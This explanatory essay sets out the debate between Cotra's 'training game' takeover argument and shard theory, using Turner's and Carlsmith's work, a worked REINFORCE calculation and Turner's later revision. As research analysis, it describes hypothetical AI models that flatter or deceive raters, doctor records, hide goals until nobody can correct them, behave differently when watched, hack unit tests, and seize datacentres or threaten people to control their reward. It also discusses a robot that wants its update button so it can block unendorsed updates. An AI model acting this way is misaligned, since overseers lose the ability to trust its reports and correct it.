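# Shard theory and the claim that trained AI models will seek reward

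## What is the dispute about?

Developers use rewards to train large AI models. The model produces an output, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers disagree about what this training leads a model to try to achieve. In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that a capable enough model would learn to work out what scores best and do it, whatever its designers intended, and that this would by default end with AI systems taking power from people. In the same month Quintin Pope, Alex Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith began to publish *Shard Theory*, a sequence of essays. They expect training to build many separate values, each tied to the kind of situation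 that formed it, and no main drive toward reward.

Saying that a model "wants" or "values" something means that, across many situations, it chooses actions that bring that thing about. Neither side's argument depends on models having feelings.

### How reward changes a model

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, the strengths of the connections between its simple units. These values start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Cotra's earlier article for general readers, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), describes training as a loop. Developers give the model an example of the task, score what it does, and slightly adjust the connections in whatever direction would have raised the score. They repeat this millions or billions of times, using a procedure called stochastic gradient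 descent to make the adjustments.

Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. To predict many kinds of text accurately, it has to learn more than crude statistics, including a good deal about cause and effect and about how people think. Developers often then train the model to imitate what a person did in a given situation.

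In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a grader scores the result with a number, called the reward. The algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model, making the actions that led to a high reward more likely in similar situations. This doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation.

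The grader can be a program or a person. For software tasks it is often a set of unit tests, short automatic checks that code returns the expected results. People are slow and expensive, so developers have them rate a small share of outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The reward model then supplies the reward every time. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a March 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra imagined people looking at perhaps one in 10,000 of a model's plans. Richard Ngo and colleagues also examine pretraining followed by human feedback in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a scholarly paper that complements Cotra's argument.

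Reward does its work by changing the network's connections. The network doesn't have to see the number, or have any notion of reward, for this to happen. (It may well have such a notion, since pretraining text includes plenty of writing about machine learning.)

A high score also doesn't show which rule the network is following. Cotra's 2021 article illustrates this with an invented class of objects, "thneebs". Suppose every thneeb in the training images has the same shape and is red. Most people would then identify thneebs by shape, but a network would likely use colour, and would pick a red object of the wrong shape over one of the right shape in another colour. Both rules get a perfect score on the training images, so once the network has learned one, further training is unlikely to switch it to the other.

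### Cotra's argument

The 2022 article applies this to a model far more capable than any that existed when Cotra wrote it. In the training setup she calls "human feedback on diverse tasks", developers use reinforcement learning, with human ratings and other measures of performance, to make one powerful network good at many difficult tasks. She picked this setup because it needed no new techniques, only more scale and harder tasks.

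Her story has a company, Magma, and a model, Alex, which works at a computer much as a remote employee would, looking at a screen and typing. Magma pretrains Alex to predict, then to imitate people at their keyboards, and then moves to reinforcement learning on mathematics, games, software, factual questions and business advice. Raters mark Alex up for being useful and ethical, and down for any harm or deceit they notice. The story rests on three assumptions:

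- *Racing forward.* Companies try to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before the point at which the models could defeat all of humanity.
- *Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far.* Larger models and harder tasks are enough, under the same training strategy, to produce systems that advance science and technology on their own.
- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard on everyday good behaviour but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

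Cotra finds the scaling assumption plausible but doesn't defend it in the article. She adopts the other two assumptions, without asserting them, to explore what would happen if nobody took special precautions. The story is also simpler than what she expected to happen. In the story, a single training run produces Alex in a world that AI has barely changed, whereas her main forecast was that capabilities would grow more slowly, across many models. She thought her conclusions would also hold in a more complicated scenario.

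By the end of training, Alex understands the world well enough to cope with new situations, and it can make creative plans toward distant goals. Magma wants both abilities because a model without them would be a poor scientist. Cotra infers that Alex would also have situational awareness, meaning it would know that it is a model in training, who is training it, and how they score it. A dog that takes food only when nobody is looking has a little of this awareness. Cotra expects Alex to have much more, like an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks. Alex wouldn't need brilliant deduction to learn these things, because it deals with human raters all day and has read about machine learning, and Magma needs it to be good at machine-learning research. Developers also tend to tell a model what it is, because that makes it more helpful.

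The argument then depends on the raters' mistakes. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun than by saying so, and Cotra would be surprised if Magma's staff had no comparable blind spots. More subtly, a model can flatter raters, or polish the part of the work they check at the expense of the part they don't. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a coding model with a limited budget for experiments. If it secretly overspends and charges the cost to another team, the final product is better and the model gets a higher rating.

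In all these cases, a model gets the highest score by knowingly departing from what its designers want. Cotra calls the general strategy "playing the training game". The model works out what will score best and does it, which means looking safe and helpful at all times and deceiving people when that would raise its score and they won't catch it.

The obvious fixes still leave Alex with an incentive to play the training game. Magma can hire more thoughtful raters, but training then rewards Alex for learning what those raters miss. It can stage temptations and punish Alex for giving in, but this rewards Alex for telling staged temptations from real ones. Penalties after the fact have a similar weakness. On the podcast, Cotra gave the example of a model that writes code to fit the unit tests and in the same week doctors some financial records. If the developers notice only the trick with the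 tests, they penalise that, and the model keeps the reward for the doctored records. Honesty can at best earn as much reward as the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that deceit would earn more.

So far the harm is modest. As Cotra points out, people bend the truth for bosses and customers all the time, and nobody treats it as a mortal danger. The danger comes when Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research, with access to the internet. Some of that research improves the chips and software the copies run on, so they grow in number and ability, and the staff lose track of what the copies are doing. The staff still issue rewards, but have to base them on rough signs such as rising profits.

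At this point, Alex can score higher by controlling the reward than by giving people roughly what they want. If Alex cares about the number in Magma's records, its copies can seize the datacentre and change the number. If it cares about people entering a high number, the copies can threaten them, and if it cares about what people believe, the copies can give them false reports. Magma could never match this reward by ordinary means, because training that always gives the maximum reward doesn't push the model to improve. Cotra stresses that Alex would be generalising *well* in such a takeover, because it would be applying what it learned in training to a new setting. If Magma caught and punished an early attempt, Alex would probably learn to be more patient.

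She thinks that, given the three assumptions, a takeover is more likely than not. She calls it the "best-guess default" rather than a certainty, and says she isn't confident of even this conditional claim. In the article's *Appendices*, she says people could still avoid a takeover by switching to a training strategy designed to prevent it, such as one that selects for good motives by examining a model's internal workings.

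### Two reasons to seek a high score

The argument doesn't require Alex to care about reward for its own sake. Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would instead have a complicated mix of other motives. Training might select Alex for reward but leave it with drives only indirectly related to reward, just as evolution selected people for leaving offspring but left them wanting friendship and money. Most such drives would still be easier to satisfy without human control.

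Her 2021 article uses a hypothetical model that designs drugs to explain why a model that doesn't care about reward might still pursue it in training. Early on, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so training happens to make the model value fundamental science for its own sake. Later the model realizes that it is in training and that its designers wanted something else. If it openly put physics first, they would notice and train it to stop valuing science. So it designs drugs diligently and waits to pursue science until nobody can correct it.

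Cotra calls such a model a Schemer. She calls a model whose real goal is human approval a Sycophant, and one that shares its designers' goals a Saint. She argues that even a model with a kind goal may have to play the training game, because raters who make mistakes would sometimes penalise it for openly acting on that goal.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, made the vocabulary more exact. He uses "training gamers" for models that understand their training and optimise for reward within an episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well. Some want that reward as an end, while schemers want it because scoring well now helps them, or other AI systems, gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat more capable than humans, on long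 and varied real-world tasks.

Researchers who run experiments on current models often use a broader word, "reward-seeker", for any model whose behaviour follows its beliefs about what the grader rewards, whatever its further reason. In that usage, a schemer in training is a reward-seeker that wants influence it can use for some other goal. Suppose the developers truthfully tell a model that a harmful act will earn a high reward. A model that values reward as an end has every reason to commit the act, but a schemer may refuse if refusing makes people more likely to trust it with power later. Carlsmith therefore treats the response to such honest tests as one of the differences between them. He thinks a model that merely wants reward could also be dangerous, because it could fake good intentions, or even try to escape human control, if that were the way to a high score.

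### The rival answer

Shard theory starts from how people learn. Pope and colleagues published twelve essays on it, beginning on 14 July 2022, with the central one, *The shard theory of human values*, in September. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, defines shards as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. Udell, in *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), extends the idea to reinforcement learners in general, both people and AI models. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that this thinking is mostly about the task. He therefore denies that models will come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily", though he allows for weaker, secondary values of that kind.

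The two camps also compare AI training to different things. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, described shard theory as based on similarities between AI training and how a person learns within a lifetime. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she leaned slightly toward comparing training to a sped-up evolution, though she granted that the recent success of neural networks somewhat favoured the comparison with human learning.

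Turner and Cotra disagree less than it may seem. Cotra is agnostic about whether Alex values reward as an end, so her argument would stand even if Turner is right about that. But it does require the strategy of working out what scores best to win out in training, whatever the motive behind it. A footnote in her article shows the weak point. When Cotra says that training gives Alex an "incentive" to play the game, she means only that playing it would earn more reward than other behaviour. She believes training would also find that behaviour, but this is a separate claim. If training builds shards, a model might keep putting effort into the task itself and never develop the general habit of asking what the grader wants.

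Good performance in training won't settle the dispute. A model that always answers honestly and one that does so only when it predicts that someone may check will give the same answers on every test the second model recognises as a test. Their answers will differ once nobody is checking. Developers who had deployed the second model, believing it was the first, would discover their mistake when they could no longer correct the model.

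The answer also affects how careful raters have to be. Cotra described two intuitions about this to 80,000 Hours. Some people think that rewarding deceit even once in 10,000 cases is enough for a model that exploits the mistakes to outscore an honest one. Others compare training to raising a child, who sometimes gets away with taking sweets but mostly gets caught, and who may grow into an adult with a real dislike of going behind people's backs. Cotra said the matter was very unclear to her, and that in early 2023 there was little experimental work on it. She suggested training models under graders who miss deception at different rates (never, one time in 10,000 or one time in 100) and testing whether each model stays honest once it is more capable than its grader.

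## How does shard theory say values are learned?

In *The shard theory of human values*, Pope and Turner describe how a baby might come to value juice, and they generalise from that example. They study people because human upbringing is the only known process that produces generally intelligent agents with human values. They use "value" loosely to mean anything learned that sways a person's decisions in some contexts, so a taste for juice and a commitment to honesty both count.

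### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's first assumption is that the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which does much of its perceiving and planning, starts out locally random. Genes fix the cortex's overall layout, including which regions connect to which, but the fine wiring inside a region holds almost no knowledge at birth. A newborn has a heartbeat and some reflexes, and tends to look at faces, but it has no concept of juice.

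Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the brain's own later inputs supply the right answers. Pope told AXRP that these predictions cover many timescales, from what the eyes will see in the next second to whether the person will soon fall ill. This is how a baby builds a world model, a learned picture of what is around it and what leads to what.

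The third assumption is that the brain has crude, inherited reward circuits. Such a circuit responds to something simple, like sugar on the tongue, and strengthens the computations that were active just before. Anything that reliably precedes a reward can become rewarding too. If a trainer always makes the same sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually works as a reward by itself.

Turner argues for this division of labour between genes and learning in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Genes can wire a circuit to the cells of the retina, because those cells sit in a predictable place, so people could well have an inborn detector for cute faces. But genes can't wire a reward directly to the thought that someone has higher status, or that a story is fiction, because learned concepts have no predictable place in the brain. Turner concludes that the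 genome hard-codes fairly simple machinery, and that people's more abstract values and biases develop from it through learning.

### From a reflex to a juice shard

Pope and Turner present their story about the baby as speculative. At first the baby moves at random or by reflex, for instance closing its hand on whatever touches it. Eventually some juice reaches its mouth, and the sugar activates a reward circuit. The brain then has to determine which of its recent computations to strengthen, a step called credit assignment.

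Udell, who tells a similar story about a lollipop, suggests one rule simple enough for genes to encode, which is to strengthen whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but not just before that. This rule would strengthen many useless twitches along with the movements that helped. But twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so later rewards wouldn't keep strengthening them, and at most they would survive as tics.

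Meanwhile, the baby is learning to recognise a juice pouch through prediction. A computation that uses this concept, such as "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it", leads to juice far more often than a blind reflex does, so it receives more reinforcement. Pope and Turner call a rule like this a heuristic. Other heuristics then develop around it. For example, if the baby has just seen a pouch and turned away, its world model still represents the pouch as being behind the baby, and rewards can strengthen the habit of turning back.

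The next step is crude planning. The baby's brain has already learned what its movements do, because it needed to know this to predict its own sensations. It can now use this knowledge in a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". Rewards strengthen that rule as well, because it works even in places where the baby has never had juice. Eventually the baby can set off for a pouch in another room.

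By this point the baby has what Pope and Turner call a juice shard. A shard consists of all the learned influences on decisions that similar past rewards have formed, in this case the rewards from drinking juice. A subshard is one component of a shard, such as the rule about reaching for a visible pouch. Shards are most active in contexts like those in which rewards strengthened them. A circuit's context is the input it receives from the rest of the brain, so it includes a memory of juice even when there is no pouch in the house, but not a pouch hidden in a cupboard that the baby knows nothing about.

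The baby has other shards too, perhaps one for playing with toys and another for being near friendly adults. If it kept turning from the juice to an adult and back again, it would get neither, so rewards favour settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the influence of shards on this choice as bidding. An active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely, and the juice shard bids for plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice. (It bids for juice, rather than for the firing of the sugar circuit, because the computations that got strengthened were about juice.)

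Bidding is less deliberate than it sounds. The juice shard consists of circuits that fire in ways that have led to juice-getting plans in the past, for instance by bringing a memory of juice to mind at a useful moment. If the baby has never tried anything like mentioning the pouch to an adult, the shard won't make the baby likely to do so, even when it would help. Pope and Turner thought most shards pursue goals only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

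### What the account explains in people

Altruism is one example. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give the same amount to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that people learned to help others mostly through rewards they got face to face, perhaps from an inborn circuit that responds to smiles. The resulting shard is therefore most active when the person in need is visible and close. CHAI gives a similar example, friendship. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke. Later, the friend's presence activates the resulting "friendship-shard" and makes spending time together more likely.

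Shard theory also has an explanation for why people hide Oreos from themselves. Pope told AXRP that this behaviour makes sense if different shards are active at different times. While someone is thinking about health in general, the active shards favour plans that keep the Oreos out of sight, since seeing them would activate the shard for eating them. Someone who gave fixed weights to eating Oreos and to being healthy would compare the two and have no reason to hide them.

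Udell extends this reasoning to larger choices. A student who dislikes her own egotism might turn down a prestigious law school because success there would reinforce it. Most people likewise avoid heroin even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits. In both cases the person foresees that a reward would change what she values, and acts on the values she has now. Udell models the larger shards as players in a bargaining game, and thinks that perfect bargaining would produce something close to an agent with a single consistent set of preferences. Pope used to expect shards to make every mutually beneficial trade, but by 2023 he doubted it, because this would require predicting every context the person will ever be in, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

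These explanations are plausible, but they account for things people already knew, many of which rival theories can also explain. Economists, for example, often explain why people hide biscuits by supposing that they give extra weight to immediate pleasure. Udell also points out that shard theory struggles to explain how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event. If simple inherited circuits handle credit assignment, it isn't clear how an adult's better understanding could improve it.

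### The same account for artificial networks

When a neural network is trained by reinforcement learning, the grader has the same role as the baby's reward circuits. The sugar circuit responds to sweetness rather than nourishment, and a grader may similarly respond only to a rough sign of what the developers want.

Credit assignment is more exact in a network than under Udell's 30-second rule, because training adjusts each connection according to its effect on the rewarded actions. But if the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the simplest algorithms still strengthen every action along the way, including the useless ones.

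A language model gets most of its world model from pretraining, where it learns by prediction, as the baby does. Udell thinks the most capable systems will need this kind of learning in addition to rewards, because rewards are too infrequent to teach a randomly wired network much about a complicated world. Shards would be subcircuits within the network. If they share the circuits that recognise things, they all use a single world model. Otherwise, each shard has its own way of dividing the world into categories, which affects behaviour only while that shard is active.

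The context of a shard in a language model is whatever information reaches the subcircuit, including the text so far and anything the network has already computed from it. On AXRP, Pope gave an example from a much simpler network, which researchers had trained to move through mazes to cheese in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network still went to the upper right. Turner's group then studied the network more closely and found two influences on its behaviour. It went to the cheese if the cheese was nearby, and otherwise it headed for the upper right. This fits shard theory well, although a small network that only solves mazes is weak evidence about large language models.

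The timing also differs, because a child's reward circuits work from birth, whereas a typical language model gets rewards only after pretraining. Pope saw *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) as a step towards the human arrangement. Researchers labelled good and bad text during pretraining, so the model learned to produce either kind when given the matching label. They could then use the label for good text to get the model to produce it.

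Pope had several reasons to expect brains and networks to learn in similar ways. A simple linear formula can predict activity in the language areas of a person's brain from a language model's internal activity on the same text, and it does this much better with a trained model than with a random one. This supports the assumption about prediction, but it doesn't show how rewards turn into values. Pope also observed that blind and sighted people have much the same morals, even though they get very different sensory inputs and evolution probably did little to prepare people for blindness. He concluded that people can learn similar values from varied experience. But someone who thought moral values were largely inborn would also expect blind and sighted people to have similar morals.

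### Chan's nine theses

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher outside the shard theory group, condensed the theory's claims into nine theses. The table restates them in plainer words. Most concern how values form and operate, and two concern what they imply for people who build AI.

| | Thesis | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent is best understood as a collection of shards. | How values form |
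| 2 | Shards mostly concern things in the agent's world model, such as juice, rather than raw sensations or reward. | How values form |
| 3 | Active shards bid for plans, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped. | How values form |
| 4 | The rule that gives out rewards is a poor description of what the agent ends up pursuing. | How values form |
| 5 | Shards that pursue a goal strategically across many contexts gradually take control of the agent from simpler ones. | How values form |
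| 6 | An agent's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and fairly little on the design of its network. | How values form |
| 7 | By planning which rewards to give and when, developers can reliably shape an AI system's final values. | What follows for AI |
| 8 | Developers needn't treat "goal misgeneralization", in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, as a separate problem. | What follows for AI |
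| 9 | Shard theory is a good account of how people form values. | How values form |

Shard theorists are less complacent than the eighth thesis makes them sound. They expect a trained system's goals to differ from the rule that rewarded it, but they hope to understand training well enough to produce good values even with an imperfect grader. This makes the seventh thesis very important, since developers can't plan for good values unless they can predict which values their rewards will produce.

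Two of the other theses look doubtful even as descriptions of people or networks. If strategic shards always won, as the fifth suggests, dieting would be easy and addiction rare. Pope himself cast doubt on the sixth in a note he added to the AXRP transcript, which says that deep learning doesn't depend much on order. He cited an experiment in which image-recognition networks of different designs learned to classify images in much the same order. This result supports the claim that design matters little but counts against the claim that values depend heavily on the path of training. Chan had reservations about all nine theses, partly because nobody had defined a shard precisely.

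### Genes, salt and conscious thought

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that shard theory leaves too little to genes. He cited heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between people. A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering almost 18,000 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49 per cent. For political values, the figure is about 40 per cent. Heritability can also rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from roughly 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood. Miller thought heritability should instead fall with age if genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and people learned everything else from experience.

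Pope told the AXRP podcast that people are not blank slates, and that his first guess for almost any trait would be half genes and half environment. He thinks genes act mostly by shaping what a person finds rewarding. Someone whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar is more likely to grow up with a sweet tooth, and someone who finds awe especially rewarding may be more drawn to religion, though Pope admitted that religion was one of the harder cases. The rise in heritability with age could also fit this view, because people need time to find the friends, ideas and habits that suit their inborn rewards.

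This seems a good reply to the heritability statistics, which show that genes matter but not how. Mathematical ability is heritable, for example, but nobody thinks that genes encode a knowledge of algebra. The figures do rule out a version of shard theory in which everyone has the same reward circuits, but Pope doesn't hold that version.

Miller's other argument is harder to answer. Genes build eyes and hearts through long chains of development that scientists only partly understand, so he thought that not knowing how genes would build a fear of death proved little. An experiment with rats suggests that genes can make use of learned concepts. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into the rats' mouths, and the rats learned to run away from the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer and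 tried to get salt water out of it, even though all their experiences with it had been unpleasant.

Pope thinks that the rats' genes provide a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt. Once it has learned that the sprayer predicts salt, an inborn response to salt deprivation can make the sprayer attractive. This explanation is reasonable, but it goes beyond the juice story because no past reward had taught the rats to seek the sprayer. Their attraction to it therefore wasn't a shard as Pope and Turner define the word. Pope accepts that genes include special mechanisms like this for needs that an animal might not survive long enough to learn about. It's unclear how many human motives work this way.

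Another doubt comes from the psychology and neuroscience of learning. The juice story resembles conditioning, in which rewards attach to particular cues and actions, but people also learn by imitation and by being told things. Their conscious goals affect what they pay attention to. A person may reach for some juice, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and stop. These top-down influences also let people connect experiences from very different situations into a single view of how to live, which seems at odds with the idea that each value belongs to its own context.

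Filan, the AXRP host, gave Pope a personal example of such an influence. Filan is a vegan, and he rejects meat on menus on principle, not because of its taste. Pope replied that this was unusual but possible, and suggested that people learn a preference for consistency, which can lead them to extend their moral concern to animals. He added that a context can consist of a person's own thoughts. A shard might become active when someone is thinking rudely and steer them towards kinder thoughts. Such shards would be far more abstract than a rule for grabbing a pouch. Pope thinks the brain also learns to reward some thoughts directly, but he didn't explain how it would learn which ones to reward.

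If shard theory were wrong about people, it could still be right about AI. Miller's objection is weaker for artificial networks, because they start with much less built in than a baby does. But shard theorists would lose their best example, since human learning is the only process they can point to that has already produced the kind of values they hope to give machines.

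## Why would a trained model not come to want reward?

The baby in the juice story ends up wanting juice, rather than the firing of its sugar circuit, because the sugar strengthened computations about juice. In July 2022 Turner made the same argument about AI models in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He was rejecting the belief, which he had held while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning, that a clever enough agent trained with rewards will try to get as much reward as it can.

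He denies a narrower claim than the title suggests. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task done to the task done without reward. A person would pass this test by choosing to get the reward of eating pizza without eating any, rather than eat pizza and get no reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Writing code to fit the unit tests isn't enough to show that a model meets the definition, because nobody has offered the model reward separately from some version of the task.

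### The robot and the button

Turner imagines a robot that learns to put trash in a can. Whenever it succeeds, a person presses a button that sends a reward, which updates the robot's network. At that moment the network is mostly processing the room around it. It may contain a rule like "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it", and the reward strengthens that rule. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if they contributed to the success. Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, so he tries replacing it with "cognition-updater", which describes what the signal does to the network.

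If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself, and the resulting update would make it more likely to press again. But Turner sees no reason why the robot would want this. Its past rewards strengthened thoughts about trash, and those thoughts decide what it does next.

A more reflective robot has a positive reason to refuse the button. It can predict that pressing the button would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash on the floor, which is a bad outcome by its current values. Turner thinks this reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have, and that it explains why people usually don't try to stimulate their own reward circuits. Udell makes the same point about heroin. A robot too simple to foresee these effects might press the button by accident and get hooked, so Turner advises keeping the button away from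 it until it can predict them.

By this argument, an agent would protect whatever values it already has. If early training had instead given the robot a habit of considering what gets the button pressed, the same foresight would give it a reason to press the button. Even a robot that cares only about trash might take the button. In a comment that Turner added to the essay, Pope remarked that the AI would probably want control of the button to prevent updates it didn't endorse. Pope classes this as seeking power rather than reward, which is a fair distinction, but the person holding the button would still lose it.

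People also provide some evidence against Turner's view. In a note to the essay, he guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. That looks like the choice a reward optimizer would make. Turner doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing, and one choice about pizza doesn't establish a reliable preference. Still, he accepts that some people strongly value reward and many value it weakly, and he calls this the best remaining evidence that an AI system could too.

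### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Textbooks on reinforcement learning contain theorems that, under certain conditions, an algorithm will reach an optimal policy, one that gets as much reward as possible. If those conditions held for the robot, and pressing the button were the most rewarding thing it could do, it would end up pressing the button regardless of what it had been thinking about during training.

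Turner uses an algorithm called value iteration to explain the problem. The algorithm keeps a table of how good each situation is. In every round, it updates each situation's value using the values of the situations it can lead to, so a large reward far away gradually raises the value of everything on the route to it. If taking cocaine is extremely rewarding, the optimal policy is to leave home and travel to get it, even if it is on the other side of the world. Real people don't learn to do this because they never try most possible actions. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents, even loosely.

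Language models mostly learn by policy gradient methods, which directly adjust the network to raise its average reward. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that one such method converges for a wide class of policies, including neural networks, but only to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy improves it. A robot that collects trash well and never goes near the button could be at a local optimum.

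Much simpler policies, which store a separate number for each action in each situation, do eventually reach the best policy overall, but this can take far too long to matter. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three actions in any situation. The algorithm gets exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples, and starts by choosing evenly among the actions. Even so, the number of updates it needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead over which rewards matter.

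Turner is therefore right that the mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained model will optimize for reward. But the theorems don't show that it won't, either. A contrived worst case is weak evidence about whether training will find an easy route to reward, and a language model needn't discover the button by trying every action, because it may have already read about such buttons.

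### A worked example

The credit-assignment argument is easier to judge with numbers. REINFORCE is one of the simplest policy gradient methods, and developers use versions of it to train today's language models. *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, explains that REINFORCE changes the policy in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and that the reward multiplies the size of the change.

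Take a policy that gives each action a score. The score is the sum of some features of the action, f_i, each multiplied by a weight, w_i. The policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. After the policy takes action *a* and gets reward R, the update to each weight is:

Δw_i = αR(f_i(a) − Σ_b π(b)f_i(b))

Here α is the step size and π(b) is the policy's probability of taking action b. The term in brackets, which appears in the paper by Sutton and colleagues, is the feature's value for the chosen action minus its probability-weighted average over all actions.

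In an invented example, a model has ten tasks with two possible actions each, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. All the weights start at zero, so the model picks each action half the time. α is 0.2. In one training batch, the model happens to choose the rewarded action once in every task.

Suppose first that each task has only its own feature, which is 1 for the rewarded action and 0 for the other. That feature's weight gains 0.2 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1, which raises the chance of the rewarded action from 50% to 52.5%. In an eleventh task, which the model hasn't seen, the chance is still 50%.

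Suppose the network has one more feature, "the grader will reward this", which is active for the rewarded action in every task. Its weight grows by 0.1 in each of the ten tasks, or 1.0 in total. In the eleventh task, the rewarded action now has a score of 1 and the other action 0, so the model picks the rewarded one with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

| Features in the network | Rewarded action, trained task | Rewarded action, eleventh task |
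|---|---|---|
| One for each task | 52.5% | 50% |
| The same, plus "the grader will reward this" | 75% | 73% |
| The same, plus the grader feature at a tenth of the strength | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| The same, plus "the wall will be blue" | 52.5% | 50% |

The same rewards and update rule produce either ten separate habits or a general tendency to do what the grader rewards, depending on what the network already represents and how strongly. If the grader feature is a tenth as strong, it gains a tenth as much weight. Its effect on the score is its strength times its weight, so that effect is a hundredth as large.

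The last row of the table comes from Turner's reply to the question of why an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training and have that thought strengthened. He asked in return why an agent working in a blue room wouldn't come to care about blue walls. In the formula, the thought "the wall will be blue" is equally true of both actions, so the bracketed term is zero and the thought isn't strengthened. A prediction about the grader differs between the actions, so Turner's comparison works only for a network that doesn't make such predictions.

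The example also shows that reward can strengthen a thought that played no part in the decision. The grader feature had a weight of zero when the model made its ten choices, so it didn't influence them. It gained weight because it was active for the rewarded actions and inactive for the others. In November 2022, Turner corrected a closely related claim in the essay. He had written that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and he changed this to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He had already allowed that training might connect a prediction of reward to an action even if the prediction hadn't affected the agent's decisions, but he thought an agent would more easily become a reward optimizer if it was making decisions for the sake of reward to begin with.

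The calculation assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas training a real network changes them as well as the weights. It also assumes that the grader feature is right about all eleven tasks and equally active in each. Its least realistic assumption is that the tasks have nothing else in common. Suppose the network also has a feature for "the user asked for this". As long as the grader rewards exactly what users ask for, that feature gains 1.0 too, and if the two features later point to different actions, the model again picks each one 50% of the time. But if the grader makes a mistake in one of the ten tasks and rewards an action the user didn't want, the user feature ends up at 0.8 while the grader feature still reaches 1.0. The model then picks the action the grader feature points to 55% of the time. This is a small version of Cotra's worry about raters' mistakes.

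Turner anticipated some of this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wrote that a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might all strengthen reward-based thinking, while only one of them would strengthen each task-specific skill. He replied that other motives would produce the same decisions as reward. The formula supports his reply, provided that those motives are equally general and the grader doesn't make mistakes.

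### What Turner took back

In 2022 Turner had a further reason to expect the first row of the table. He thought reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to want it early in training, before other goals were in place, and that a system at that stage wouldn't know what reward was. People fit this pattern well, since they love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

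Turner was picturing a robot that learns everything through its rewards, but a language model is pretrained before it gets any rewards. He had noted in the original essay that he hadn't yet analysed what pretraining would change. On 19 December 2025 he withdrew the argument in a follow-up. Pretrained models already have the concept of reward, so they could have thoughts about it from the start of reinforcement learning, and training could strengthen those thoughts.

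The follow-up was mainly about "reward hacking", the cheating that language models do on tasks like coding. Turner argued that this cheating was nearly all specification gaming. A model that writes the expected answers straight into its code has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but this doesn't show that it cares about the number the tests produce. He therefore didn't think the cheating had refuted him, though he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022.

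One reason was the concession, since rewards could now build shards that seek reward. Another was that pretraining text contains many stories and arguments in which clever AI systems pursue reward whatever the consequences. A model that has learned this stereotype, and takes itself to be a clever AI system, might act it out. Turner had also found language models much easier to steer than he expected. He thinks this is good for safety, but it also means that a developer who wanted a reward optimizer could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to put reward first. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning wouldn't produce one on its own.

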